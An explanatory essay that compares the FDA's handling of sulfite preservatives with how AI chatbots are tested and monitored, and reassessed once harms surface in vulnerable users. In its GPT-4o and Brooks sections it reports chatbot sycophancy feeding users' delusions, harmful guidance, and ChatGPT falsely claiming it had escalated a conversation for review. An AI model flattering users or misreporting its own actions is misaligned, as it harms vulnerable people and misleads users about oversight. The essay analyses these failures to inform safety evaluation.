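# Reassessing deployed AI systems after harms surface in sensitive subpopulations

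## How additives and AI systems reach the public before rare harms are known

A sensitive subpopulation is a small group of people harmed by an exposure that most others tolerate. Regulators of food, drugs and chemicals have long used the idea, which also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). A chatbot that millions of people use without trouble may feed the delusions of a user prone to psychosis, or respond badly to someone in a suicidal crisis. A program that reads medical scans may fail on patients unlike those its maker tested it on. Such harms are usually discovered after release, because too few people use the product before then for rare cases to appear. Developers and regulators must then decide what to do about a product that serves nearly everyone well.

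Sulfites, six sulfur-based preservatives, are the best documented older case of such a decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had treated them as safe since 1958. In the 1980s it learned that they could cause severe and occasionally fatal reactions, mainly in some people with asthma. The agency kept sulfites on the market, required labels, banned one group of uses, and lost a court case over another.

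### Who counts as sensitive

Papazian's *Sulfites* (1996) gave FDA's estimate that one in a hundred people, and about 5 percent of people with asthma, are sensitive to these preservatives. *Sulfites* (2000), written by FDA staff for Food Safety Magazine, put the number of Americans at risk at about 500,000, though one in a hundred would have been well over two million. Nobody had a firm count, partly because sensitive people are hard to identify and may not know they are sensitive.

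People who know they are sensitive to an additive can protect themselves only as far as they know what is in a product. An emergency department once treated six patients who had eaten the same brand of salsa, which contained 1,800 parts per million of sulfite, compared with roughly 700 in other brands. According to Food Safety Magazine, one of the six knew she was sensitive but ate the salsa because its label wrongly called it "fresh". A woman whom Papazian interviewed avoided wine and shrimp because of her sensitivity, but nearly died from french fries, which she had never suspected.

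Other people are sensitive to sulfites without knowing it. An FDA safety officer told Papazian that they may have heard that sulfites cause reactions but not connected this to their own health problems. They won't realize that a warning addressed to "sulfite-sensitive persons" applies to them.

People can also become sensitive to sulfites. The first reaction can come at any age, sometimes not until the forties or fifties, according to Grotheer, Marshall and Simonne in *Sulfites*. For people who become sensitive, decades of eating sulfited food without harm are weak evidence that the next meal will be safe. The allergist Ron Simon told Papazian that doctors could not tell which came first, the asthma or the sulfite sensitivity, because some people's first experience of asthma was a sulfite reaction.

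All of this applies to AI too, with complications. An adult diagnosed with bipolar disorder may know that staying up all night talking to a chatbot is risky, but someone yet to have their first psychotic episode does not. A person can enter a suicidal crisis within days and later come out of it. Minors know their own age, but the system may not have that information. A medical model puts patients at risk if its maker tested it on too few people like them, which neither patient nor doctor can easily find out. As with Simon's puzzle, it is an open question whether long chatbot use aggravates an existing vulnerability or can create one.

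### The law of 1958

Cut fruit and vegetables turn brown because an enzyme, polyphenol oxidase, converts phenols into compounds that link up to form dark pigment. Sulfites disable the enzyme. They also hold back bacteria in wine, prevent black spots on shrimp, bleach cherries and weaken dough to make better crackers. They kept peeled potatoes bound for restaurants looking fresh for hours or days, at levels that could reach 500 or 1,000 parts per million. Grotheer and colleagues date their use as a food additive to 1664.

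For most of that time, no government checked such substances in advance. The Institute of Medicine's *Legal Aspects of the Food Additive Approval Process* (1997) explains that under the US food laws of 1906 and 1938, a company could put a new chemical in food without telling anyone. The FDA might first hear of it when something went wrong. To get the food off the market, the agency generally had to prove a reasonable possibility of injury, which could require lifetime feeding studies in animals. In the early 1950s, a US House committee reported the FDA's estimate that food contained about 700 chemicals, of which only 428 were known to be safe.

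Congress responded with the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, which moved the burden of proof to industry. A company could no longer use a food additive until FDA had issued a regulation declaring that use safe. But the definition of "food additive" left out any substance "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. For a substance to qualify, qualified experts must generally agree that adequate evidence shows it is safe under the conditions of its intended use. The evidence can be scientific or, for a substance already in food before January 1, 1958, what the statute calls "experience based on common use in food".

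The reason for accepting long use was largely practical. FDA's commissioner told Congress that the exemption would make studies of table salt unnecessary (Gaynor, Bonnette and colleagues, 2006, *FDA's Approach to the GRAS Provision*). The reasoning is also sound, because people would almost certainly notice if a food that millions had eaten for generations commonly caused immediate poisoning.

But that argument covers only harms that people would recognise. A reaction that affects perhaps one person in a hundred, and looks like an ordinary asthma attack, can go on for a very long time without anyone linking it to the lettuce. The law made this worse because a lack of evidence of harm could count in favour of old substances. The Institute of Medicine paper notes that courts held that such a lack of evidence could not make a substance GRAS, at least not without evidence of common prior use.

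People's exposure to sulfites had also changed. When the FDA acted against sulfites on raw produce in July 1986, its commissioner, Frank Young, said people had used them for thousands of years in foods such as wine and dried fruit, but researchers had studied the danger only since 1983. He added that two-earner families were eating out more and encountering sulfites at salad bars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Bans Use of Sulfites on Some Foods*. The long history of sulfites in wine was therefore weak evidence that treated lettuce was safe.

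### How FDA changed its mind about sulfites

FDA drew up its early GRAS lists, which named hundreds of ingredients, without assessing the safety data in detail. In 1969, after new evidence forced the agency to remove the sweetener cyclamate, President Nixon ordered a critical evaluation of the remaining ingredients. According to Gaynor and colleagues, outside scientists convened by the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB) reviewed the literature on each substance and reported to FDA. If the agency agreed that a substance was safe, it published a proposal to "affirm" GRAS status, took public comments and issued a final rule. The scientists recommended that 72 percent of the substances keep their status and that only 1 percent lose it immediately.

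In 1982, FDA proposed to affirm that sulfites, a group of preservatives, were generally recognized as safe (GRAS). Consumers and doctors responded with reports of bad reactions, which raised doubts about the preservatives' safety. *Reacting to sulfites* (Lecos, 1985) reports that by mid-September 1985 FDA had about 850 complaints alleging adverse reactions, with 20 reported deaths. The agency had meanwhile commissioned FASEB to review sulfites again. The last entries below concern potatoes and come from FDA's notice withdrawing its rule, *Sulfiting Agents; Withdrawal of Regulation Revoking Gras Status* (1994).

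| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | FDA considers sulfites GRAS under the new amendment | Papazian |
| 1982 | FDA proposes to affirm their GRAS status; reports of reactions arrive | Papazian |
| 1985 | FASEB finds sulfites safe for most people but a hazard to people with asthma and others who are sensitive | Papazian |
| 1986 | FDA requires labels to declare sulfites and bans them on raw produce | Food Safety Magazine |
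| 1990 | FDA revokes GRAS status for "fresh" potatoes in March; a federal court voids the rule on procedural grounds in August | FDA |
| 1994 | FDA formally withdraws the potato rule | FDA |

Sulfites never entirely lost their "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) status. The current federal regulation, eCFR's *Sulfur dioxide*, still lists the compound as GRAS except in meats, in foods that supply vitamin B1, and on produce that is raw or presented as fresh.

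### How AI systems reach their users

No federal statute in the United States requires a developer to get an agency's approval before releasing a general-purpose chatbot. The developer trains and tests the model, perhaps pays outsiders to look for failures, and decides when to release it. Some developers let government testers examine a model before release, but these tests have focused on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and are unlikely to reveal how the model affects a lonely user over three months. After release, consumer-protection agencies can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, and injured people can sue.

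The programming interface lets other companies also decide how a model is used. One of them can build a companion chatbot, a conversational system for ongoing personal or emotional relationships, on a model its developer intended mostly for office work. Similarly, the restaurant, not the manufacturer of the sulfite powder, chose to treat the salad bar with it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires more of developers, but they do not need a licence for a chatbot or the European Commission's approval to release a model. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when the computation used to train a model exceeds a set amount.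 The Commission can demand information and impose fines.

In the United States, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a medical device, and FDA reviews most AI devices before sale. Strictly, "approval" applies to the highest-risk devices, whose makers must show that the device itself is safe and effective. The great majority of AI devices instead receive "clearance", for which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take a separate route called De Novo classification. Clearance partly resembles the 1958 law, because an earlier product's presence on the market replaces part of the proof. The chain of earlier products can reach back to devices sold before Congress passed its device law in 1976.

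In the EU, a medical AI product usually reaches the market without review by a government agency. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the manufacturer classifies its own product. For most diagnostic software, it must then hire a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, to audit its quality system and technical file. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer applies the CE mark that permits sale.

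Whether device law applies depends, as with the GRAS provision, on the use the maker intends. A chatbot that its developer does not offer for medical purposes will normally need no device review, even if many people ask it about chest pain.

### Release decisions and GRAS conclusions

Federal authority over food safety dates from 1906, and the approval system for additives dates from 1958, when GRAS status exempted sulfites from it. So when Grotheer and colleagues write that sulfites "have been approved for use in the United States since the 1800s", "approved" can only mean that no federal authority had yet objected. A chatbot is likewise "approved" when its developer decides to release it and no official objects. No regulator has licence terms to reopen, and anyone who wants to reassess the decision must first find out what the developer tested and what it assumed about its users.

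Food law allows a similar decision. A company may conclude for itself that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), keep its reasoning private and start selling. Logan and Chan explain in *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra* that FDA's control over such conclusions begins only after marketing. *From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agency proposed in August 2026 to make companies notify it, though they still wouldn't need its approval. The court in the case Logan and Chan discuss upheld the voluntary system in 2021, but it cited a study of more than 450 GRAS determinations, all made by experts with financial ties to the manufacturer. An AI company's safety staff have the same conflict of interest because they judge their own employer's product.

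Food companies still work under a stricter rule than chatbot developers. A company that relies on science to conclude that an ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS) needs evidence of the same quantity and quality as FDA would require to approve an additive, ordinarily including published studies. The conclusion covers a particular use, and if it is wrong, the ingredient is an unapproved food additive and the company may not sell it. Chatbot developers have no comparable standard of proof, and a product that fails its users does not move into a stricter legal category. Commercial buyers also check ingredients. According to the Institute of Medicine paper, few food processors will accept an ingredient without documents showing that FDA has approved it or acknowledged it as GRAS. Most people who open a chatbot don't ask for similar documents.

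AI developers sometimes disclose more than food companies do. Several publish long accounts of their safety tests, while a food company can keep private its conclusion that an ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS). Legally, though, a US chatbot is closer to a food chemical before 1958. Companies tested those chemicals too, because they feared enforcement, bad publicity and lawsuits, but the law let a careless firm skip the tests.

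### Where an AI system differs from a preservative

Sodium bisulfite was the same compound in 1994 as in 1958, but a chatbot can change from one week to the next under the same name, because its developer may retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or adjust the filters around it. A complaint from March may concern a version that no one can use in June, and reassuring test results can become outdated just as fast. But a correction can also reach every user of a hosted system within hours. Medical devices change more slowly because significant changes generally need a new FDA review, unless they fall within a plan the maker described in advance.

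The salsa with 1,800 parts per million of preservative was equally strong for everyone at the table, and only their bodies differed. A chatbot, however, bases each reply on what the user has written. If the model is prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users instead of correcting them, it may support one user's belief in a persecution plot and give the next user a sensible recipe. The sensitive person therefore helps produce the harmful exposure, and a healthy tester who types ordinary questions may never see it.

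The developer of a hosted chatbot can watch it in use. A sulfite supplier did not see the meals its product went into, and FDA learned of reactions because patients and doctors wrote to report them. Chat logs record what the system said, to which account and for how long, and a developer can search them for signs of distress without waiting for a complaint. Privacy law and the company's own promises limit these searches. The logs also cover only the conversation, so they seldom show what happened to the person afterwards. A developer that lets others download its model and run it on their own machines does not have these logs.

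## Why testing misses harms in small groups, and how they are measured in live use

A developer can search chat logs only after people start using its system. Before then, the developer relies on tests, most of which average the results across all participants.

### How an average hides a small group

Suppose a developer compares two versions of a chatbot by asking users whether each reply helped. With the old version, 80 percent of replies help, both for users prone to delusions and for everyone else. With the new version, the figure falls to 40 percent for the 1 percent of users who are prone to delusions and rises to 82 percent for the rest. The overall score rises to 81.6 percent, so the developer releases the new version. The score would still have risen, to 81.2 percent, if the new version had never helped those users at all.

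Drug-safety researchers call it effect modification when the effect of an exposure depends on another trait of the person. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that investigators who do not check for it see only the average effect, which can hide important differences between groups. They cite studies suggesting that two common classes of blood-pressure drug, taken alone, work less well in Black patients and leave them with more heart disease and stroke.

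The usual remedy is to analyse each group separately, which requires a record of who belongs to which group. Drug trials record age and sex, but a chatbot developer rarely knows which users have a family history of schizophrenia, and some of those users don't know it either. Dividing the data into many groups also produces false positives. If an analyst tests twenty separate groups at the usual 5 percent significance level and no real differences exist, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive.

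User ratings are an even worse guide, because users may like the responses that harm them. A man whose chatbot agrees that he has made a historic discovery may well press the thumbs-up button, and his rating then counts in favour of the version that is harming him.

### How many testers it takes to see one case

Suppose a developer tries a system on n people and none of them is harmed. If each person's risk of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before that chance falls to 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3 when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

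If a test on n people finds no cases of a harm, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A test on 3,000 people could therefore find no cases of a harm that affects one user in a thousand, which would be 800,000 people in a product with 800 million users.

The same arithmetic gives the number of testers a developer needs. Suppose 1 percent of users are sensitive and the system harms 5 percent of those. The overall risk is then one in 2,000, and the developer needs about 6,000 randomly chosen testers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If every tester is sensitive, 59 are enough for the same chance. The random test needs so many people because only about 60 of the 6,000 are sensitive, and the other 5,940 cannot reveal the harm.

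Whether a test detects a harm depends on how long it lasts as well as how many people it includes. When researchers report no serious adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Hammad and colleagues imagine a trial in which 6,000 patients each take a drug suspected of causing liver failure for six months, or 3,000 person-years in all. If no patient's liver fails, the rule of three puts the upper bound at one case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally strikes one person in 100,000 a year, the trial could not rule out that the drug multiplies the risk almost a hundredfold. Similarly, testing a chatbot with 6,000 people for an hour each would not reveal a harm that takes three weeks of nightly conversation to develop.

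Even when a case appears, the developer may not recognise it, because people also have psychotic episodes and suicidal crises without using a chatbot. One crisis among 59 vulnerable testers may have nothing to do with the system. Showing that the system caused extra crises requires a comparison group and many more people.

Staff can still learn a lot by testing how the system responds to messages a vulnerable person might write. In 2020, an app called Replika was offering artificial friends built on an OpenAI language model. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Thousands of ordinary users might never have encountered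 this failure. However, her method shows only what the model writes, not how it affects the person reading it.

In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people they had recruited to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study was large enough to show such a pattern in loneliness or mood, but too small to study psychosis. OpenAI later estimated that about 7 users in 10,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a group of 981 would include fewer than one such person on average.

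### A medical test that isolates the group

Medical AI is easier to test in this way, because a tester can write many patient traits into the record. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, half real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions. One contained no social details about the patient, and each of the others placed the patient in a different social group, defined by traits such as race, income, housing or sexual identity. The clinical facts stayed the same, so any change in a model's advice had to come from the patient's stated social group or from chance.

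The researchers collected more than 1.7 million answers and compared them with doctors' judgements and with the answers to the unlabelled version of each case. For patients in some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as the clinical facts justified. The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation more often for patients labelled as homeless or Black.

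An overall score could easily miss harm to a small group. If a model refers a group that makes up 1 percent of patients for assessment six times as often as it should, and treats everyone else correctly, total referrals rise by only 5 percent. A hospital comparing this month's referrals with last month's would probably attribute the rise to ordinary variation.

The study used written cases, so it does not show how many real patients received an assessment they did not need, and a doctor could overrule the advice. The method also depends on knowing which trait to vary, so researchers cannot use it for traits that no record shows yet, such as whether a patient will become psychotic months later.

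### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI revised it every few months. To make an update, engineers have the model write answers, score them using several reward signals, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For the April update, they added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also changed how the model handled memory and recent data.

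Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal based on them likely made the model more agreeable.

The engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users a new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Staff called the winner HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Results from offline tests, which use prepared questions instead of live users, also generally looked good, including tests of the model's behaviour.

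OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model before a release, gave a different result. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

Accounts differ on how clearly staff identified the problem. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but that some were more worried about tone and style and some had said the model "felt" slightly off. By either account, managers knew before release that staff responsible for judging the model's manner had doubts about it.

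OpenAI released HH anyway, because the numbers were favourable and the only evidence against it was people's impressions. The company later called this "the wrong call". But the numbers were little evidence of how HH affected vulnerable users. OpenAI has said only that the A/B group was small. If it had included 100,000 people, about 70 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to the company's later estimate. Even if all 70 had disliked HH, they could hardly have changed the preference score, and some might have loved it.

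The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a café that would serve soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

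None of the tests OpenAI required before releasing a model measured sycophancy, although a competitor, Anthropic, had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. Staff also tested answers about suicide and health.

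Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one. A short test would probably have caught HH, since ordinary users noticed the flattery within days. Slower harm is harder to catch, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Nina Vasan directs a Stanford lab that assessed GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model. She found it better at recognising mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges.

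The withdrawal also left part of the problem in place. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which it described as more balanced, but that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in a post were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, and OpenAI has since retired it.

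HH failed publicly because many people noticed the flattery and disliked it. People who believed the flattery had less reason to complain. In March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI had the logs but did not yet know how common such conversations were.

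### OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users

OpenAI published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) and claimed that its newest model responded much better. The last column below applies the estimated percentages to the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
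|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several of these signs, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

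To make the estimates, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing each kind of conversation. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release in August. OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the figures could change materially as its methods and users changed.

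When a condition is this rare, even a low rate of false positives can make up most of the estimate. A detector that wrongly flagged 7 users in 10,000 would give a figure of 0.07 percent even if no user had been psychotic or manic. Detectors can also undercount, and one that misses half the real cases reports half the true number.

Analysts can correct for this if they know both error rates. The true share equals (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate), where sensitivity is the proportion of real cases the detector catches. If a detector flags 0.07 percent of users, catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of other users, the true share is about 0.025 percent, roughly a third of the raw figure. OpenAI acknowledged that it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, but its announcement included no error rates, sample size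 or margin of error. The figure of 560,000 people is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

There is little new data with which to update the earlier prevalence estimate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published in May 2026, contained no new prevalence figures. The company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026). Any later estimate should be compared with earlier ones cautiously, because OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be comparable. A rise could mean that more users are in trouble, that more people in trouble have started using ChatGPT, or that the company has changed its definitions.

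### Why distress is a poor count of harm

OpenAI counted people whose conversations showed signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal or psychotic in any given week even if chatbots did not exist, and some of them would mention it to ChatGPT. The 0.15 percent would include a user who writes about a plan to die, receives a good answer and calls a helpline.

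The count can also miss people who were harmed. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, spent much of May 2025 believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that the world's fate depended on discoveries he had made. Someone in that state may write excitedly and coherently for weeks, and a detector designed to flag distress may miss them. Others stop using the chatbot before the worst happens, so their logs don't record it. The share of users harmed could therefore be higher or lower than 0.07 percent.

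Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15 percent of the population, are among the most vulnerable to constant validation. That range is an estimate of how many people might be susceptible, and most of them will never have a crisis. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. That count includes only cases that someone told the reporters about.

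Hammad and colleagues prefer incidence, the number of new cases in a period, to prevalence, the share of people who have a condition, because prevalence also depends on how long people live with it. They recommend comparing the observed rate with the rate expected in a similar population that has not used the product. For chatbots, that would mean comparing the rate of first psychotic episodes among heavy users with the rate among similar people who rarely use one. OpenAI can get hours of use from its logs, but the diagnoses are in medical records that it does not hold.

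Developers can also search for bad replies instead of distressed users. In Sheahan (2026), *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an OpenAI researcher had reasoning models search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsened and judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one, the assistant kept giving a user tactics for making a girl cry while the user grew more anxious about whether she would reply.

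This search can find faults that nobody thought to test for, and a twofold difference is enough to make the flagged conversations worth reading first. It probably works less well for delusions that please the user, since a person told he is a genius may grow happier with every reply. The real chats given to Sheahan's models also came only from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If people who discuss their mental health are more likely to switch that setting off, the sample will contain too few of them.

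### False alarms

A sample is enough to estimate how common distress is, but helping a particular person requires identifying them, which is much harder when almost everyone is well.

Imagine a detector that catches 95 percent of users who show signs of psychosis or mania and correctly passes over 99 percent of the rest. Run it on a million users, with OpenAI's prevalence of 0.07 percent:

| | Show signs | Show no signs | Total |
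|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 665 | 9,993 | 10,658 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 989,307 | 989,342 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,658 people the detector flags, 665, or about 6 percent, actually show the signs. The other 94 percent are false alarms, such as novelists, students writing an essay on schizophrenia, and people worried about a brother. In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI compares this problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

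Better accuracy would help, but for half of its flags to be correct, this detector would have to correctly clear about 99.93 percent of unaffected users. Running a second check on everyone flagged is easier. If the second detector were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 86 percent of the users flagged by both would be real cases. In practice, a convincing short story about a man whose neighbours read his thoughts might fool both, so the true figure would be lower. The second check would also miss about 5 percent of the real cases the first one caught.

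Searching groups where cases are more common also works, for the same reason that 59 sensitive testers can replace 6,000 random ones. If 2 percent of people who talk to a chatbot through most of the night showed signs of mania, about 66 percent of the same detector's flags in that group would be correct. But this search would miss anyone whose crisis happens in the afternoon.

OpenAI has tried to improve detection by giving its models more context. A question about medicine doses may look harmless by itself but alarming in light of what the user said last week. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that it keeps for a limited time and uses when a serious concern arises. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because an error in a note can cause false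 alarms in later conversations. The company has so far concentrated on self-harm and harm to others, so users whose delusions involve neither may benefit less.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. A novelist loses little if the chatbot suggests a break, but is seriously harmed if a stranger reads their chats or police visit their home. Other users may then learn to hide what they most need to talk about.

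### Privacy and human review

OpenAI already does some of this reading. Al-Sibai reported that, under the company's policy, a small team reviews conversations when the company detects that a user is planning to harm others. The reviewers can ban the account, and the company may refer the case to the police if the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI's announcement of the policy angered many users.

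While resisting a demand from the New York Times for users' chats, OpenAI also said that it planned to encrypt messages on the user's own device, so that not even the company could read them. Automated systems would look for danger, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might reach a small, carefully vetted group of people. If the company does this, the detectors will be harder to check, because someone has to read a sample of the flagged chats to work out how often an alarm is false, and some of the unflagged chats to find missed cases.

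Applied to 800 million weekly users, the imaginary detector would flag about 8.5 million people a week. At five minutes per person, reading their chats would occupy nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that was assigned to search millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. One former member felt that the job was like reading people's diaries.

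Privacy can't fully explain why the team is so small. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) describes leaked documents that show people reading users' prompts, including some with sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. If strangers may read conversations to improve the product, it is hard to argue that privacy is a reason not to read them to find out whether the product is hurting someone. The stronger objection is that users should know about both uses of their conversations and have some say in them.

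Trained reviewers also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether the model's replies in mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, even though they had the whole reply and time to consider it. A reviewer who has minutes to decide whether a stranger is delusional or writing fiction probably does no better. Disagreement about the right answers limits how well developers can measure a detector's accuracy.

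A flag is useful only if every later step also works. If a detector catches 95 percent of emergencies, reviewers correctly identify 80 percent of those, and 90 percent of the resulting alerts arrive in time, the whole system succeeds in about 68 percent of emergencies. OpenAI offers parents alerts when a teenager appears to be planning self-harm. In October 2026, Chakarian covered a report that these safeguards had failed to alert parents. A developer that tests only its detector will miss such a failure.

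Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's transcripts and found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. It falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag.

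## How reports of harm are collected

Automated detectors and reviewers miss some harms, which then become known only if someone reports them. In passive surveillance, regulators wait for affected people, doctors or firms to send in reports. The FDA learned of sulfite reactions mainly this way.

### From public comments to a monitoring system

FDA staff had monitored reports of sulfite reactions since 1980, according to Food Safety Magazine (2000). But the reports that changed the agency's mind came in response to its request for public comments on its 1982 proposal. They described reactions ranging from tight chests and hives to fatal shock.

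The comment period collected reports of adverse events, though nobody had designed it to. Adverse events are harms that follow use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. FDA's proposal prompted these reports by publicly calling sulfites safe, which gave people who had seen otherwise a reason to write and an address to write to. Chatbot developers release and update their products without any such proposal, so their critics have no equivalent occasion to report harms.

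In 1985 the FDA's food centre set up a computer database, the Adverse Reaction Monitoring System. It took complaints from individuals and their physicians about foods, additives, colourings, and vitamin and mineral supplements (Magnuson, 1997, *Postmarketing Monitoring of Food Additives for Safety*). It received complaints about sulfites and a much larger number about aspartame, a sweetener that had reached the US market in 1981.

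*Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, describes how FDA handled the aspartame complaints. Staff at FDA's food centre read each complaint first. If they judged a reaction severe and related to the product, a district office interviewed the person, collected any medical records and wrote a case report. A board of epidemiologists, toxicologists and physicians then reviewed the case.

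When the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) looked at the aspartame complaints in 1984, many were unusable because they lacked basic facts about the person and essential information about the symptoms. FDA field staff had to go back and interview people with a questionnaire the CDC had written.

### Grading severity and evidence

By June 1999, the FDA had received 1,132 sulfite complaints. Food Safety Magazine reports that 799 contained enough information for staff to grade the reaction, and that staff classed 388 of these, or 49 percent, as severe. The corresponding figure for aspartame was about 9 percent.

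The other 333 sulfite complaints make the overall share of severe reactions uncertain. It could be anywhere from 34 percent, if all 333 were mild, to 64 percent, if all were severe. In 1990 the Los Angeles Times' *FDA to Ban Sulfites on Potatoes, Cites 4 Allergy-Related Deaths* reported that most of the reactions were mild. That may have been true, but it would have given readers little idea that staff would class nearly half of the gradable cases as severe.

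The severity of a reaction is separate from the likelihood that the product caused it. A fatal asthma attack after dinner may have had nothing to do with the food, while a mild rash that returns whenever someone eats dried apricots is probably caused by them. Bradstock, Serdula and colleagues (1986), in *Evaluation of reactions to food additives*, graded 231 aspartame complaints by adapting criteria that doctors used for drug reactions. They ranked each complaint by what happened when the person stopped consuming aspartame and when they tried it again. A symptom that went away and then came back ranked higher than one that had occurred once.

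### Why reporting was voluntary for food

Drug manufacturers must by law report adverse reactions to drugs, while doctors and patients can choose whether to report, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025). An FDA officer told Papazian that reporting was voluntary for sulfites and other food ingredients, but mistakenly said that the legal duty to report drug reactions fell on doctors or drug companies.

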